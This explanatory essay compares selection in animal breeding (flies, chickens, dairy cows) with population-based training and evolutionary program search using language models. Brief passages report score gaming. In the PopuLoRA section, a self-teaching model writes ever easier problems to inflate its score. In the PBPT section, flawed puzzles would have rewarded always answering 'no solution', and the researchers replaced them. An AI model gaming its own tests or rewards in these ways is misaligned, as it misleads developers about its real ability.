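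Garland proposes testing such explanations more directly, by selecting on the supposed cause and seeing whether performance changes with it. Here, a breeder would select flies for weight alone and then measure their speed. Garland cautions that even a positive result could mislead, because both traits might depend on a third, unmeasured trait.

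## Fly wings, chickens and dairy cows: pulling correlated traits apart

The flies selected in the wind tunnel became both faster and heavier. A breeder who wanted fast, light flies would have to select for speed and low weight together, which only works if some genes affect one trait more than the other. For two traits with the same heritability and spread, the genetic variance of their sum is proportional to 1 + rA, and that of their difference to 1 − rA, where rA is the genetic correlation. When rA is 0.9, the difference has about 5% as much genetic variance as the sum. If the measured traits have the same correlation, selection changes the difference a little under a quarter as fast as it would change the sum. A strong correlation therefore makes two traits slower to separate but doesn't prevent it. Whether they stay separated after selection ends depends on the genes' other effects.

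### A wing proportion shared by 111 species

Body parts usually change in proportion to size in a regular way, which biologists describe with the equation

log(trait) = log(a) + b · log(size)

The slope, b, measures how quickly the trait increases with size. The intercept, log(a), sets the trait's level at a given size. A breeder can raise the intercept by keeping flies whose trait is large for their size. The slope is harder to select on, because one fly provides only one point on the line. But a breeder can make the line steeper by keeping large flies with a high value of the trait and small flies with a low one. *Individual Cryptic Scaling Relationships and the Evolution of Animal Form* (Frankino, Bakota and colleagues, 2019) describes models in which every genotype has its own scaling line, which is hidden because each animal grows to only one size.

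Bolstad and colleagues (2015), in *Complex constraints on allometry revealed by artificial selection on the wing of Drosophila melanogaster*, selected on a scaling relationship in wing shape. Its slope is nearly the same in 111 species of fruit flies and their relatives, after at least 50 million years of separate evolution. In 26 generations, selection moved the slope to the edge of the range found among those species, which shows that development allows other slopes. When selection stopped, the flies quickly lost the change.

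Part of any response to selection can depend on gene combinations that reproduction later breaks up, but this explained only a small share of the loss. Natural selection against oddly shaped wings also seemed unlikely to be the cause, because the lines that Bolstad and colleagues had selected on the intercept had even more unusual wings and kept their new shapes. The team therefore proposed that natural selection had removed the genes that changed the slope because those genes had harmful effects on other traits.

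They reached this explanation by elimination and did not identify the other traits. The comparison with the intercept lines is also less decisive than it looks, because those lines would have kept their shapes anyway if selection had fixed the relevant variants.

A later experiment, reported in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings* (Brändén and De Lisle, 2026), found that flies with wing shapes further from the average reproduced less successfully. Each fly spent two days in a vial with a brown-eyed rival of the same sex and a brown-eyed mate, and the offspring's eye colour later showed which of the two rivals had produced them. Across 1,806 flies with complete records, the effect was about ten times as strong in males as in females.

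Brändén and De Lisle also think that side effects of genes are probably responsible. The flies lived in vials where flight hardly mattered, and flies that lacked certain wing veins showed no loss of fitness, but there were only 29 of them, so a sizeable loss could have gone undetected. The general pull toward the average that they measured is too slow to explain what happened to Bolstad's flies, because in their model of long-term evolution it takes about 4,000 generations to halve a deviation. The genes that changed the slope must have had much more harmful side effects, or the rapid loss had another cause.

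In *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, Cai (2026) proposes a different reason why wing shape evolves so slowly. Mutations often affect size and shape together, so natural selection that keeps size near an optimum also removes variation in shape. In Cai's simulations, strong selection on size alone made every measure of shape diverge about a hundred times more slowly. As Cai's model predicts, real flies have unusually little genetic variation in wing size relative to the rate at which mutation supplies it. But size doesn't explain the harmful effects that Brändén and De Lisle found, because their result held after they adjusted for it.

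In butterflies, selection quickly changed forewing size relative to hindwing size, despite a strong genetic correlation between the two. When the males competed for mates in a natural environment, those with normal proportions had a large advantage. This opposing selection came from outside the animal, so it might not show up in a laboratory population where the breeder chooses the mates.

### The Virginia chickens

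In 1957 researchers in Virginia crossed seven partly inbred lines of White Plymouth Rock chickens and began selecting only for weight at eight weeks, high in one line and low in the other. They gave every generation the same type of feed. According to *Haplotype Purging after Relaxation of Selection in Lines of Chickens*, they chose 8 males and 48 females per line at first, rising to 14 and 56, from about 150 to 250 birds. *Bidirectional Selection for Body Weight on Standing Genetic Variation* gives effective population sizes of about 32 for the high line and 38 for the low line.

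By generation 40, the high line averaged 1,522 grams and the low line 181 grams, a more than eightfold difference, according to *Imputation-Based Fine-Mapping Suggests That Most QTL in an Outbred Chicken Advanced Intercross*. The founders had averaged about 793 grams across the sexes, so the high line had nearly doubled in weight and the low line had shrunk to less than a quarter of the founders' weight. *Standing genetic variation as a major contributor to adaptation* reports a sixteenfold difference by generation 57 and describes the response as steady throughout.

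The two lines diverged steadily, but Pettersson, Johansson and colleagues (2013), in *Dynamics of Adaptive Alleles in Divergently Selected Body Weight Lines of Chickens*, report that the low line reached a plateau after about 25 generations while the high line kept responding. They attribute the plateau to reduced fitness. Some low-line birds were anorexic, and chicks that hardly eat are unlikely to go on to breed.

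The researchers relaxed selection in an offshoot of each line after about 44 generations. Nine generations later, Pettersson and colleagues found that the offshoots had lost somewhat more genetic variation than the lines still under selection. They attribute this to natural selection removing variants that had changed body weight but reduced the birds' general fitness. The difference was small, especially between the low line and its offshoot, but gene frequencies had diverged more between those two than between the high line and its offshoot. This fits a greater loss of fitness in the low line.

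Most of the response in both lines seems to have come from genetic variation already present in 1957, because the lines carry different variants in about 100 regions of the genome. The high line also appears to have benefited from a new mutation. A variant on chromosome 1 started to spread between generations 40 and 45 and reached every sampled bird within about five to ten generations.

### Faster growth and leg health in broilers

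Commercial breeders changed growth as dramatically as the Virginia researchers, but they could not ignore birds that were too unhealthy to sell. For the trial of old and modern broilers that Hill cites, *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003) gives these weights at 42 days, averaged over both sexes:

| Strain | 1957 diet | 2001 diet |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 control | 539 g | 578 g |
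| 2001 commercial | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

Hill attributes about 80% of the improvement to breeding, but the share depends on the diet used for the comparison. On the old diet, switching from the old strain to the new one adds 1,587 grams, or 74% of the total difference. On the new diet, the same switch adds 2,094 grams, or 98%. The new diet added only 39 grams to the old strain but 546 to the new one, so much of the benefit of better feed came from having birds that could use it.

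More of the modern birds died by a given age. By 42 days, mortality averaged 3.6% in the 2001 strain and 2.1% in the control. But Hill reports lower mortality in the modern strain at the same body weight, because its birds reach that weight sooner. On its own era's feed, the 2001 strain reached 1,815 grams in 32 days, while the control would have needed 101. A farmer who sells chickens by weight may therefore lose fewer birds with the modern strain.

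Leg health got worse as growth improved, and then recovered. That trial did not record leg problems, but the breeding company Aviagen compared its 2005 lines with unselected controls from the lines' 1972 ancestors. At 42 days the modern birds weighed 2,595 grams and the controls 1,216, yet 75% of the modern birds had good leg health, compared with 68% of the controls. Hill cites other data showing that leg traits had been declining until breeders began to select for them. Aviagen was assessing its own birds, and a quarter of them still did not have good legs. Even so, the recovery would be hard to explain if fast growth inevitably made legs worse.

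Body fat followed a similar course. In a trial of birds from 1991, the commercial strain had 5.9 percentage points more carcass fat than the control. In the 2001 trial the fat gap was 5.3 points, although the gap in body weight had grown by 0.82 kilograms. The reversal is small, but fat had at least stopped increasing with weight.

Breeders handle the conflict between growth and reproduction partly by selecting different lines for different traits. *Role of nutritional and metabolic status on the pullet to hen transition* explains that they select male lines mainly for growth and efficiency, and female lines for reproduction as well as growth. They then cross the lines to produce the chickens that farmers raise for meat. They get more eggs this way without having to maximize both growth and egg production in one population.

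### Higher yields and lower fertility in dairy cows

Average milk yield in US Holsteins roughly doubled in almost 50 years, from about 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms a year. Hill attributes about half of the increase to genetic change, an estimate based on relatives whose working lives overlapped. Fertility fell by around 1% a year over the same period. In the UK, genetic trends have been towards longer intervals between calvings, more inseminations per pregnancy and leaner cows.

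The leaner cows suggest one way high yields could reduce fertility. A cow often loses weight in early lactation because she uses more energy than she eats, and she may not become fertile until she starts gaining again. Genes that direct more energy into milk can prolong this period. Feeding can help, but the downward genetic trend means that breeding was making the problem worse.

A farmer comparing cows in one herd could easily miss this conflict. Good feed and care help a cow both produce milk and conceive, so the highest-yielding cows may be no less fertile than the others even if the genetic correlation is negative.

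Hill describes a major shift in breeding programmes in response to these declines, from selecting for production alone to also selecting for fertility and health. Fertility still varied genetically, so breeders could select for it, but this was difficult because fertility has low heritability and is often harder to record than milk yield.

### The cost of protecting a second trait

Breeders can protect a second trait by including it in the score. In index selection, they rank animals by a weighted sum of traits, such as

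I = X + wY

where X and Y are the animal's two measurements and w is the number of points of X that the breeder will give up for a point of Y.

In the earlier example of a correlated response, both traits had a standard deviation of 10 and a heritability of 0.3, with a genetic correlation of −0.4. Assume also that good conditions improve both traits just enough to leave the measurements uncorrelated. Each trait then has an additive variance of 30, and their genetic covariance is −12. The response of either trait is

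i × (its genetic covariance with the index) / (standard deviation of the index)

With w = 0.4, the covariance of X with the index is 30 − 0.4 × 12, or 25.2. For Y it is −12 + 0.4 × 30, which is zero. The standard deviation of the index is 10 × √(1 + 0.4²), or 10.8. If the breeder keeps the top 20%, for an intensity of 1.40, X gains 3.3 points per generation and Y stays where it is. Other weights give the following changes:

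| Index | Change in X | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | +4.2 | −1.7 |
| X + 0.4Y | +3.3 | 0.0 |
| X + Y | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| X − 0.4Y | +4.5 | −3.1 |

Holding Y steady costs the breeder 22% of the gain in X. Improving both traits equally costs more than half of it.

The last row is the best index for a breeder who values only X. Since the genetic correlation is negative, a low Y suggests that an animal carries genes for a high X. Using this information adds about 0.3 points to the gain in X, but Y falls nearly twice as fast as when the breeder ignores Y. Measuring a trait therefore does not protect it unless the breeder also values it.

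Breeders generally decide what a unit of each trait is worth, then calculate the weight for each measurement with the formula b = P⁻¹Ga. Here a is the list of values, b is the list of weights, G contains the genetic variances and covariances, and P contains the variances and covariances of the measurements. The formula gives more weight to informative measurements, but it depends on estimates of G that may be inaccurate or out of date.

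Protecting Y sacrifices more of the gain in X when Y has a low heritability. If the heritability of Y is 0.05 instead of 0.3, selecting on X alone lowers Y by only 0.7 points per generation. But preventing that decline requires a weight of 0.98 on Y, which cuts the gain in X by 40%, from 4.2 to 2.5. Most of the variation in Y is now noise, so the breeder rejects many animals with good genes for X because they had bad luck with Y. Better information about an animal's genes for Y reduces this loss. For example, a dairy bull can have many daughters, and their average fertility is a much better guide to his genes than a single cow's record is to hers.

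US dairy breeders added a fertility measure, daughter pregnancy rate, to their main index in 2003. Later that decade they began to use genomic selection, which predicts an animal's genetic merit from DNA markers, so they could choose bulls before the bulls had daughters. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle as a result of genomic selection*, found that the genetic trend in fertility then changed from close to zero to clearly favourable. Milk yield also improved faster than before. The trade-off remained, but more accurate predictions and shorter generations let breeders improve both traits.

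Selection on several traits has also worked for a long time in laying hens. Hill cites a comparison of a 1993 commercial population with unselected controls founded from 1950 stock. The modern hens began laying 28 days earlier, laid on 73% of days instead of 57%, and produced eggs 7 grams heavier. They weighed almost the same as the controls.

An index may become less effective over time, though. If the genetic correlation between two traits becomes more negative under selection, as it apparently did for speed and duration in the running mice, each gain in one trait comes with a larger loss in the other.

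### Traits outside the index

Adding Y to the index barely protects a third trait that the breeder doesn't measure. Suppose Z has the same heritability and spread as the other two traits and the same genetic correlation of −0.4 with X, but no genetic link to Y. If the breeder selects on X alone, Z falls by 1.7 points per generation. Under the index that keeps Y steady, Z still falls by about 1.6, and the small improvement comes only from the slower gain in X. If Z shared genes with Y, the index would give it some accidental protection, but the breeder couldn't know how much without measuring Z or a related trait.

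Natural selection may also protect an unmeasured trait if animals with low values die or fail to breed. On farms, good feed, veterinary care and artificial insemination can weaken this protection. Some problems also appear too late, or too rarely, to stop an animal from becoming a parent.

In broilers, for example, larger muscles need more oxygen and more blood flow. *The Impact of Cardiovascular Health and Welfare on Meat Quality* describes how the lung's blood vessels in susceptible birds may be unable to carry the extra flow, which overloads the right side of the heart. Breast muscle fibres can also outgrow the small vessels that supply them. According to the review, fast growth does not inevitably lead to either problem. But a breeder who records only weight, breast yield and feed efficiency cannot select directly against these problems, and may favour affected birds that survive long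 enough to score well.

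## Population-based training: copying the winners during learning

A network copied in population-based training (PBT) starts with everything its parent has learned so far. Breeding has no equivalent, because a broiler chick inherits its parents' genes but still has to grow from an egg. Copying this learning affects both how fast a PBT population improves and how fast it loses variation.

### The procedure

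Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced PBT at the AI company DeepMind. A developer starts many networks in parallel, each with its own random weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its own settings. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Each network then goes through a cycle:

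1. It trains for a set period under its current settings.
2. The system scores it, if necessary on a measure that training cannot optimise directly, such as the quality of a translation.
3. If its score is in the bottom 20%, it discards its own weights and settings and copies those of a random network in the top 20%.
4. The system multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2 at random, but leaves the copied weights alone.
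5. The network resumes training.

The networks don't have to wait for one another, so the whole process takes about as long as training a single network.

A copy has the same weights as its parent, so it inherits all of the parent's real advantage and loses only the luck in the parent's score. That luck can be considerable, because in the experiments that used reinforcement learning, which trains a network by rewarding successful behaviour, the score was the average of only ten recent attempts.

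The networks also improve through ordinary training between rounds, which would raise the population's average even without selection. In the Price equation, this improvement belongs to the transmission part. To find out what selection added, Jaderberg and colleagues trained the same number of networks independently, with random settings that never changed. This baseline, called random search, serves as an unselected control line.

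PBT beat random search in most of these comparisons. With 40 networks, it raised the best agent's average from 93% to 106% of human performance across 15 levels of a 3D game environment. With 80 networks, it raised the average on four Atari games from 147% to 181%. The gain was much smaller in translation, where the test score rose from 22.30 to 22.65 over a baseline whose settings developers had already tuned heavily.

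PBT did best against random search when networks copied both weights and settings. In a test with 20 networks on four game levels, this full version won on all four. Networks that copied only weights won on two levels and lost on two, and those that copied only settings lost on three.

### How one lineage takes over

Suppose a population has 40 networks, and in each round one copy of each of the top 8 replaces the bottom 8. One network and all its descendants outrank all the others from the start. This lineage doubles each round, growing from 1 member to 8 in three rounds. It then fills all the top 8 places, so it gains 8 members per round and makes up the whole population after seven rounds. If each losing network instead copies a random member of the top 8, as in the original method, the lineage doubles in the early rounds only on average.

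A lineage can also take over by luck. If the scores were random and redrawn every round, 40 networks copying the winners would still all descend from one founder after about 130 rounds on average. The number of surviving lineages can't rise, because PBT never adds new founders.

Jaderberg and colleagues traced the ancestry of two populations, one trained to play an Atari game and the other to generate images. In both, all the final networks descended from a single initial network, although some large groups descended from other initial networks had survived for a long time. This result alone doesn't show that the shared ancestor was better than the other initial networks. The final networks weren't necessarily alike either, because training keeps changing each copy, but copies start out identical and have little time to diverge if rounds of copying follow quickly.

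Small populations did worse, as they did in the fly experiments. Jaderberg and colleagues found that results with 10 or fewer networks varied more and were often poorer, which they attribute to a lack of diversity. These are the average final scores of the best network on two Atari games, over three repeats:

| Networks | Amidar, random search | Amidar, PBT | Ms. Pac-Man, random search | Ms. Pac-Man, PBT |
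|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,742 | 1,511 | 5,635 | 5,509 |
| 20 | 1,645 | 2,454 | 5,280 | 5,714 |
| 40 | 1,947 | 2,752 | 6,177 | 8,124 |
| 80 | 2,055 | 3,018 | 6,506 | 9,001 |

With 10 networks, PBT did no better than random search on these games, but slightly better on the other two the researchers tested. With 20 or more, it did better on all four.

### Settings that help too early

PBT selects networks by their current performance, but the developer wants the best network at the end of training. These goals can conflict. Lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score immediately because the weights settle down, but a high rate lets the network keep making large changes. Good hand-written schedules usually keep the rate high for much of training and lower it later.

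For example, suppose that cutting the rate adds 3 points at once but only 0.1 points per round after that, while networks that keep the high rate gain 0.5 points per round. The high-rate networks would take the lead in the eighth round, but in the population of 40, a lineage that made the cut at the start would have replaced all the others by the seventh. A breeder who selects young animals on early weight would face the same problem if early weight had a negative genetic correlation with adult weight.

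Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021), in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, measured how much this greediness reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. They ran PBT with 50 networks, took the learning-rate schedule that had produced the best one, and used it to train a new network from scratch. The new network classified 71.7% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.6% for a schedule tuned by hand, because PBT had cut the learning rate too early.

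Their fix was to divide the population into groups, one of which competed on current scores as before. The system judged networks in the other groups by how quickly copies of them improved when trained with the next group's settings. The resulting schedule reached 76.5%, which almost closed the gap. But the method assumes that faster improvement now leads to a better result later, and it needs extra networks to measure the rate of improvement. Other researchers replaced the random changes in settings with statistical predictions of which settings would work. This made the search more efficient, but it still selected on short-term scores.

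### Two kinds of collapse

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the problem to how often selection happens, and describes two ways frequent selection can trap a population. In hyperparameter collapse, networks with lower learning rates win in the short term and their copies end up with still lower rates, until no network can move far enough to find a better solution. In diversity collapse, repeated copying fills the population with similar networks, even if their settings are good.

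Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 networks into four groups of eight. The groups select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, so in a run of a billion steps the fastest group goes through 1,000 rounds and the slowest only 20. Within each group, altered copies of the best two networks replace the worst two. Another two can give way to better networks from other groups, under rules that depend on where the better network comes from:

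- If it comes from a slower group, the faster group copies both its weights and its settings.
- If it comes from a faster group, the slower group copies only its weights and combines them with the settings of its own best network.

The second rule lets slow groups benefit from quick progress without also inheriting a learning rate that is too low.

Doulazmi and colleagues compared the methods on simulated robots that learn to move, repeating each experiment seven times. The typical scores after 50 million and 1 billion steps were:

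| Task | Random search, 50M | PBT, 50M | Random search, 1B | PBT, 1B | MF-PBT, 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

After a billion steps, PBT was behind random search on four of the five tasks. The Walker2D result looks like a selection limit. PBT's score hardly changed between 50 million and 1 billion steps, despite about 950 more rounds of selection. The score of the unselected networks doubled over the same period. The simulated robot was clearly capable of walking better, so PBT had not reached a physical limit. Hopper is different because random search hardly improved there either.

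To separate the two kinds of collapse, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every network the same fixed hyperparameters, so that only weights could spread and hyperparameter collapse was impossible. PBT still sometimes fell behind networks that trained independently. This is good evidence that copying itself can do harm, though the researchers inferred the loss of diversity from scores rather than measuring how similar the networks had become. On Walker2D and HalfCheetah, PBT beat the independent networks when hyperparameters were fixed and did worse when it could change them. The Walker2D plateau therefore probably came mainly from the hyperparameters.

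Selecting less often helped. Most versions of PBT with a single longer interval beat random search, but the best interval differed by task, at 50 million steps on Humanoid and 25 million on HalfCheetah. MF-PBT matched or beat every single-interval version. Four groups that never exchanged networks did worse, so dividing the population wasn't enough on its own. Breeders who split fly populations also had mixed results, but they selected at the same rate in every group.

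A larger population was a less reliable remedy. Increasing the population to 80 networks greatly improved PBT on Hopper but did not solve the problem on Walker2D. On Humanoid, PBT did worse with 64 networks than with 32. The researchers suggest that a larger population finds an attractive but poor solution sooner, such as running on one leg, and copying then spreads it. In Robertson's theory, gene effects simply add up, so a population can't get stuck on a poor combination.

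Restoring the best networks from earlier in training also had mixed results. It helped on Hopper, where some runs had suddenly lost much of their performance. On Humanoid, the saved networks soon all used the same poor solution, so restoring them added nothing new.

### Restarts and longer intervals

Developers rarely know the best interval in advance. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) describes a method that starts with a short interval and, whenever progress stalls, restarts with the interval doubled. At each restart, half of the networks get new random weights, and the rest get a scaled-down copy of good weights with noise added. The networks with random weights are new founders, which ordinary PBT never adds.

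The researchers tested the method with eight networks on eight tasks in image classification and robot control. It clearly outperformed five earlier versions of PBT with untuned intervals. When they chose the best of four intervals for each task, one earlier version scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant and the tuning took four times as much computation.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time on four of the tasks. Keeping the interval constant reduced performance the most. Either copying the old weights unchanged or restarting from entirely random weights also reduced it substantially, so a restart evidently has to keep some of what the networks have learned while changing it enough to let them leave a poor solution.

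Theory indirectly supports the importance of the interval. In *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026) describe PBT with the kind of equation biologists use for selection and mutation. They prove that the population's average setting moves toward the best one if there is a single best setting and selection is strong enough. But the proof assumes a very large population whose weights settle almost completely before selection changes the settings, so that a setting's score reflects its long-term value. Greed arises when selection happens before the weights have settled, so the theorem does not rule it out in practice.

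### A population of language models

Developers have mostly used PBT on game-playing agents and simulated robots. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) applies it to the later stage of training in which a language model attempts tasks and receives a reward when a program confirms its success. This training can be unstable, and a model whose performance collapses may not recover.

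Their method, PBPT, trains eight copies of a model (called learners) in parallel. It updates only a small set of added weights in each, known as an adapter. The rules are more cautious than in the original PBT, because scores on small sets of tasks are noisy:

- Only the bottom two learners can change, and only after at least 40 minutes since their last change.
- If a learner is moderately behind the best one, it keeps its weights and the system alters some of its settings.
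- If it trails by more than one standard deviation of the population's scores, and by more than 5% of the best score, it copies the weights of a leading learner or of an earlier version that scored at least as well as the current best.
- A learner that copies weights takes each setting at random from either its own list or the donor's, and the system then alters some of them.

The last rule reshuffles settings, somewhat as sexual reproduction reshuffles genes, but the weights still come from a single parent. The system compares learners after equal running time, so a learner doesn't rank higher just because it used more computation.

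The baseline was eight independent learners with the same model, hardware and training time. Xu and colleagues selected learners on one set of tasks and reported results on another. The percentages below are averages over the last fifth of training. "Best" means the learner that scored highest on the selection tasks.

| Test | Independent, average | PBPT, average | Independent, best | PBPT, best |
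|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata (logic puzzles) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Nemotron (mathematics, coding and other tasks) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| AppWorld, normal (using apps through code) | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| AppWorld, challenge | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

PBPT also had a higher average on a fifth test, Gaia2, in which models act as personal assistants. The gains in the average are consistent, but a developer who needs only one model will care more about the best learner. PBPT improved the best learner on Nemotron and the normal AppWorld tasks but barely did so on Enigmata, and on the harder AppWorld tasks the best independent learner scored higher than PBPT's best. Part of the benefit therefore comes from improving weak learners, much as selection in the wind tunnel made more flies reach a speed that some could already reach.

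#### Where the gains came from

PBPT helped most when the initial settings were poor. Xu and colleagues gave Enigmata learners a learning rate that was too high, along with other plausible but bad settings. The independent learners improved at first and then deteriorated to an average of 40.9%. Copying weights without changing settings reached 70.1%, and full PBPT reached 76.4%, so copying alone supplied about four-fifths of the gain. When the initial settings were good, changing them made practically no difference.

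On Nemotron, changing settings without copying weights raised the average only from 49.3% to 52.2%. Independent learners given PBPT's final settings from the start did better than the original baseline but worse than PBPT. A second full PBPT run reached 59.8%, close to the first, so the result was not due to chance in one population.

Some of the improvement could have come from how the system tested the models. PBPT could change the evaluation temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and so raise a score without improving the model. With a fixed temperature, the Nemotron average was 58.6%, so temperature changes explain little of the 11-point gain.

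A faulty test would be a more serious problem. Before the experiments, the researchers found that about half the boards in one family of sliding puzzles were unsolvable, so a model could have earned half the marks by always answering "no solution". They replaced the boards because both ordinary training and selection would have rewarded that answer.

#### What stayed diverse

The learners' settings remained varied, but their performance became much more uniform. The population used two training objectives throughout the main Enigmata run, and in the run with poor initial settings, six learners finished with one objective and two with the other. In a Nemotron experiment with a larger model, the standard deviation in performance between learners was 0.6 points under PBPT and 3.4 among the independent learners.

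Xu and colleagues don't report how many of the original lineages survived. In the main Enigmata run, probably only one or two did. That run had 82 replacements among its eight learners. If each replacement had copied another learner at random, all eight would have shared one ancestor after about 49 replacements on average. Copying mainly from leaders should speed this up, although copying from old versions could revive a lost lineage.

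A run with 16 learners raised the best test score from 79.4% to 81.0%, but it used twice as much computation. The score is also the highest from any single learner, so the larger population had more chances of a lucky result. In that run, accuracy increased as the models' answers became less random. This may just mean that the models had become confident in correct answers, but it could also leave them fewer new approaches to discover. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more direct approach to this loss of variety, in which five language-model adapters are trained with added weights for diversity.

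#### Whether PBPT reached a plateau

Xu and colleagues report no plateau attributable to selection, but they did not test for one. Most runs lasted 66 hours, long enough for at most about 100 changes per learner. In one of the Humanoid experiments, PBT improved for 340 rounds before it stopped. Rounds in the two systems are not equivalent, but the language-model runs may have been too short for a similar collapse to appear.

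There was no obvious sign of greedy selection either. On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early in training and fell later, and learners tended to make more attempts at each task as training went on, which resembles a sensible schedule. But the researchers did not compare different intervals between selections, so longer intervals might have worked better.

### Teachers and students

A population can also plateau because its tasks have become too easy. Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues (2026), in *PopuLoRA*, studied language models that write their own programming problems and then solve them. When one model did both, it wrote simpler and simpler problems, so it soon solved nearly all of them and its score reached a ceiling before its ability did. After 100 steps, some of its programs only multiplied a number by three.

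PopuLoRA instead trains four teachers and four students. Teachers get more reward when students fail, but none if every attempt fails, which removes the incentive to write impossible problems. Every ten steps, new adapters made from strong members replace the weakest teacher and the weakest student. Some of these adapters combine the weights of two parents. In a separate test, such a combination kept its performance on the different types of problem its parents had learned, so learned abilities can be mixed, not only settings.

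Over 200 steps, the teachers' problems became more complex and continued to include new types, while the range of the single model's problems stopped growing early. The population averaged 27.0% on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, compared with 17.3% for the single model. Each adapter received as much training as the single model, so the population received about eight times as much.

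Selection probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. One teacher and one student, with no rivals to select between, also avoided the collapse and beat the single model on most tests. Creus Castanyer and colleagues therefore attribute the improvement mainly to separating the two roles, which stopped the model that wrote the problems from also controlling how hard they were to solve.

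## Language models that rewrite programs: when evolutionary search stalls

In PBT the networks themselves change. In evolutionary search the language model usually stays fixed, and the population consists of programs that the model rewrites. The best-known system of this kind is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the rest of the process to natural selection:

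1. The system picks some of the better programs from an archive.
2. A language model reads them and writes altered versions.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
4. The best of those that work correctly join the archive, where they can become parents.

The archive also preserves variety, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two methods for this. One divides the programs into islands that evolve mostly apart, like the partly isolated groups of flies in the bristle experiments. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best of each type, so a short program doesn't have to outscore a long one to be kept.

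This process has produced new results in mathematics and engineering. AlphaEvolve found better bounds for several open mathematical problems, and researchers have used it to establish new results on how hard some optimisation problems are to approximate. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, faster matrix multiplication and circuit design among its applications. In 2026 engineers applied AlphaEvolve to computing on encrypted data with Google's AI chips. Similar systems are now freely available, and one of them, described in *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

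Evolutionary search with language models still requires much human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and working out which scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. We therefore can't tell from a good final program how much repeated selection, the language model's first attempts and the way people set up the problem each contributed.

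### Rewriting without selection

In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) removed selection to study the language model's contribution. They gave a model a program, asked for a variant, and replaced the program with the variant if it was valid. They repeated this 300 times to form a chain.

The programs were written in a small language for steering an agent around a grid. The researchers counted how many different programs and how many different structures each chain visited. For example, "if there is a wall ahead, turn left, otherwise move forward" and "if there is a hazard on the right, do nothing, otherwise turn right" are different programs with the same structure, because only their conditions and actions differ.

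They first ran 150 chains with one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. With most wordings, new programs appeared steadily for the first 50 to 100 steps and then became rare. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 structures in 300 steps. They then repeated four of the wordings 30 times each. The last row of the table shows a conventional method that replaces a random part of the program with random code:

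| Instruction | Different programs | Different structures |
|---|---|---|
| "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" | 269 | 140 |
| "Create a program with minor but meaningful modifications" | 52 | 6 |
| "Produce a program that has been slightly restructured" | 44 | 16 |
| "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" | 52 | 1.7 |
| Random replacement, without a language model | about 270 | 143 |

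The random method kept finding new structures, so the programming language was not too small. Some of the language model's chains ended up alternating indefinitely between two programs.

Selection can't have caused this loss of variety, because the researchers accepted every valid change. The model had stopped producing new variation. In the fly populations, mutation kept adding variance, and a larger population could accumulate more of it. A larger population of programs would help less if the same model kept rewriting them into the same few structures.

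But variety alone isn't enough. Random replacement produces many structures without regard to the program's purpose, whereas a language model can make changes that suit the task. Programs with the same structure can also behave very differently. Gurkan and colleagues measured variation only in the code, so they don't know how much useful variation the chains lost.

The choice of model also mattered. With the same four instructions, one Claude Sonnet 4 chain visited only six programs, all with the same structure, while one GPT-5 Mini chain visited 225 structures when allowed to reason before answering. Reasoning also increased variety in the Gemini model. But the researchers ran each model only once per instruction, and none of the seven models was among the strongest available by late 2026. The results also leave open whether selection would break these repetitive patterns by giving a model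 different programs to rewrite.

### Better parents or fresh attempts

If rewriting adds little new variation, a developer might do just as well by asking the model to start afresh each time. Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, compared the two approaches on equation discovery, in which the model sees data and has to find the formula behind them. Each method attempted 25 problems three times, with 100 model calls per attempt. Li counted a problem as solved if the formula was almost exactly right on data from outside the training range:

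| Method | Solved (of 75) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, independent attempts | 16 | 0.049 |
| Rewriting selected parents | 16 | 0.045 |
| Asking the model to combine several strong parents | 11 | 0.200 |
| Combining terms outside the model | 50 | 0.000000005 |

Selection had practically no benefit, and asking the model to recombine good formulas made the results worse. Almost 99% of the recombined formulas were valid, so invalid formulas don't explain the worse results. The quality of a run's first, independent attempts predicted very well whether the run would succeed.

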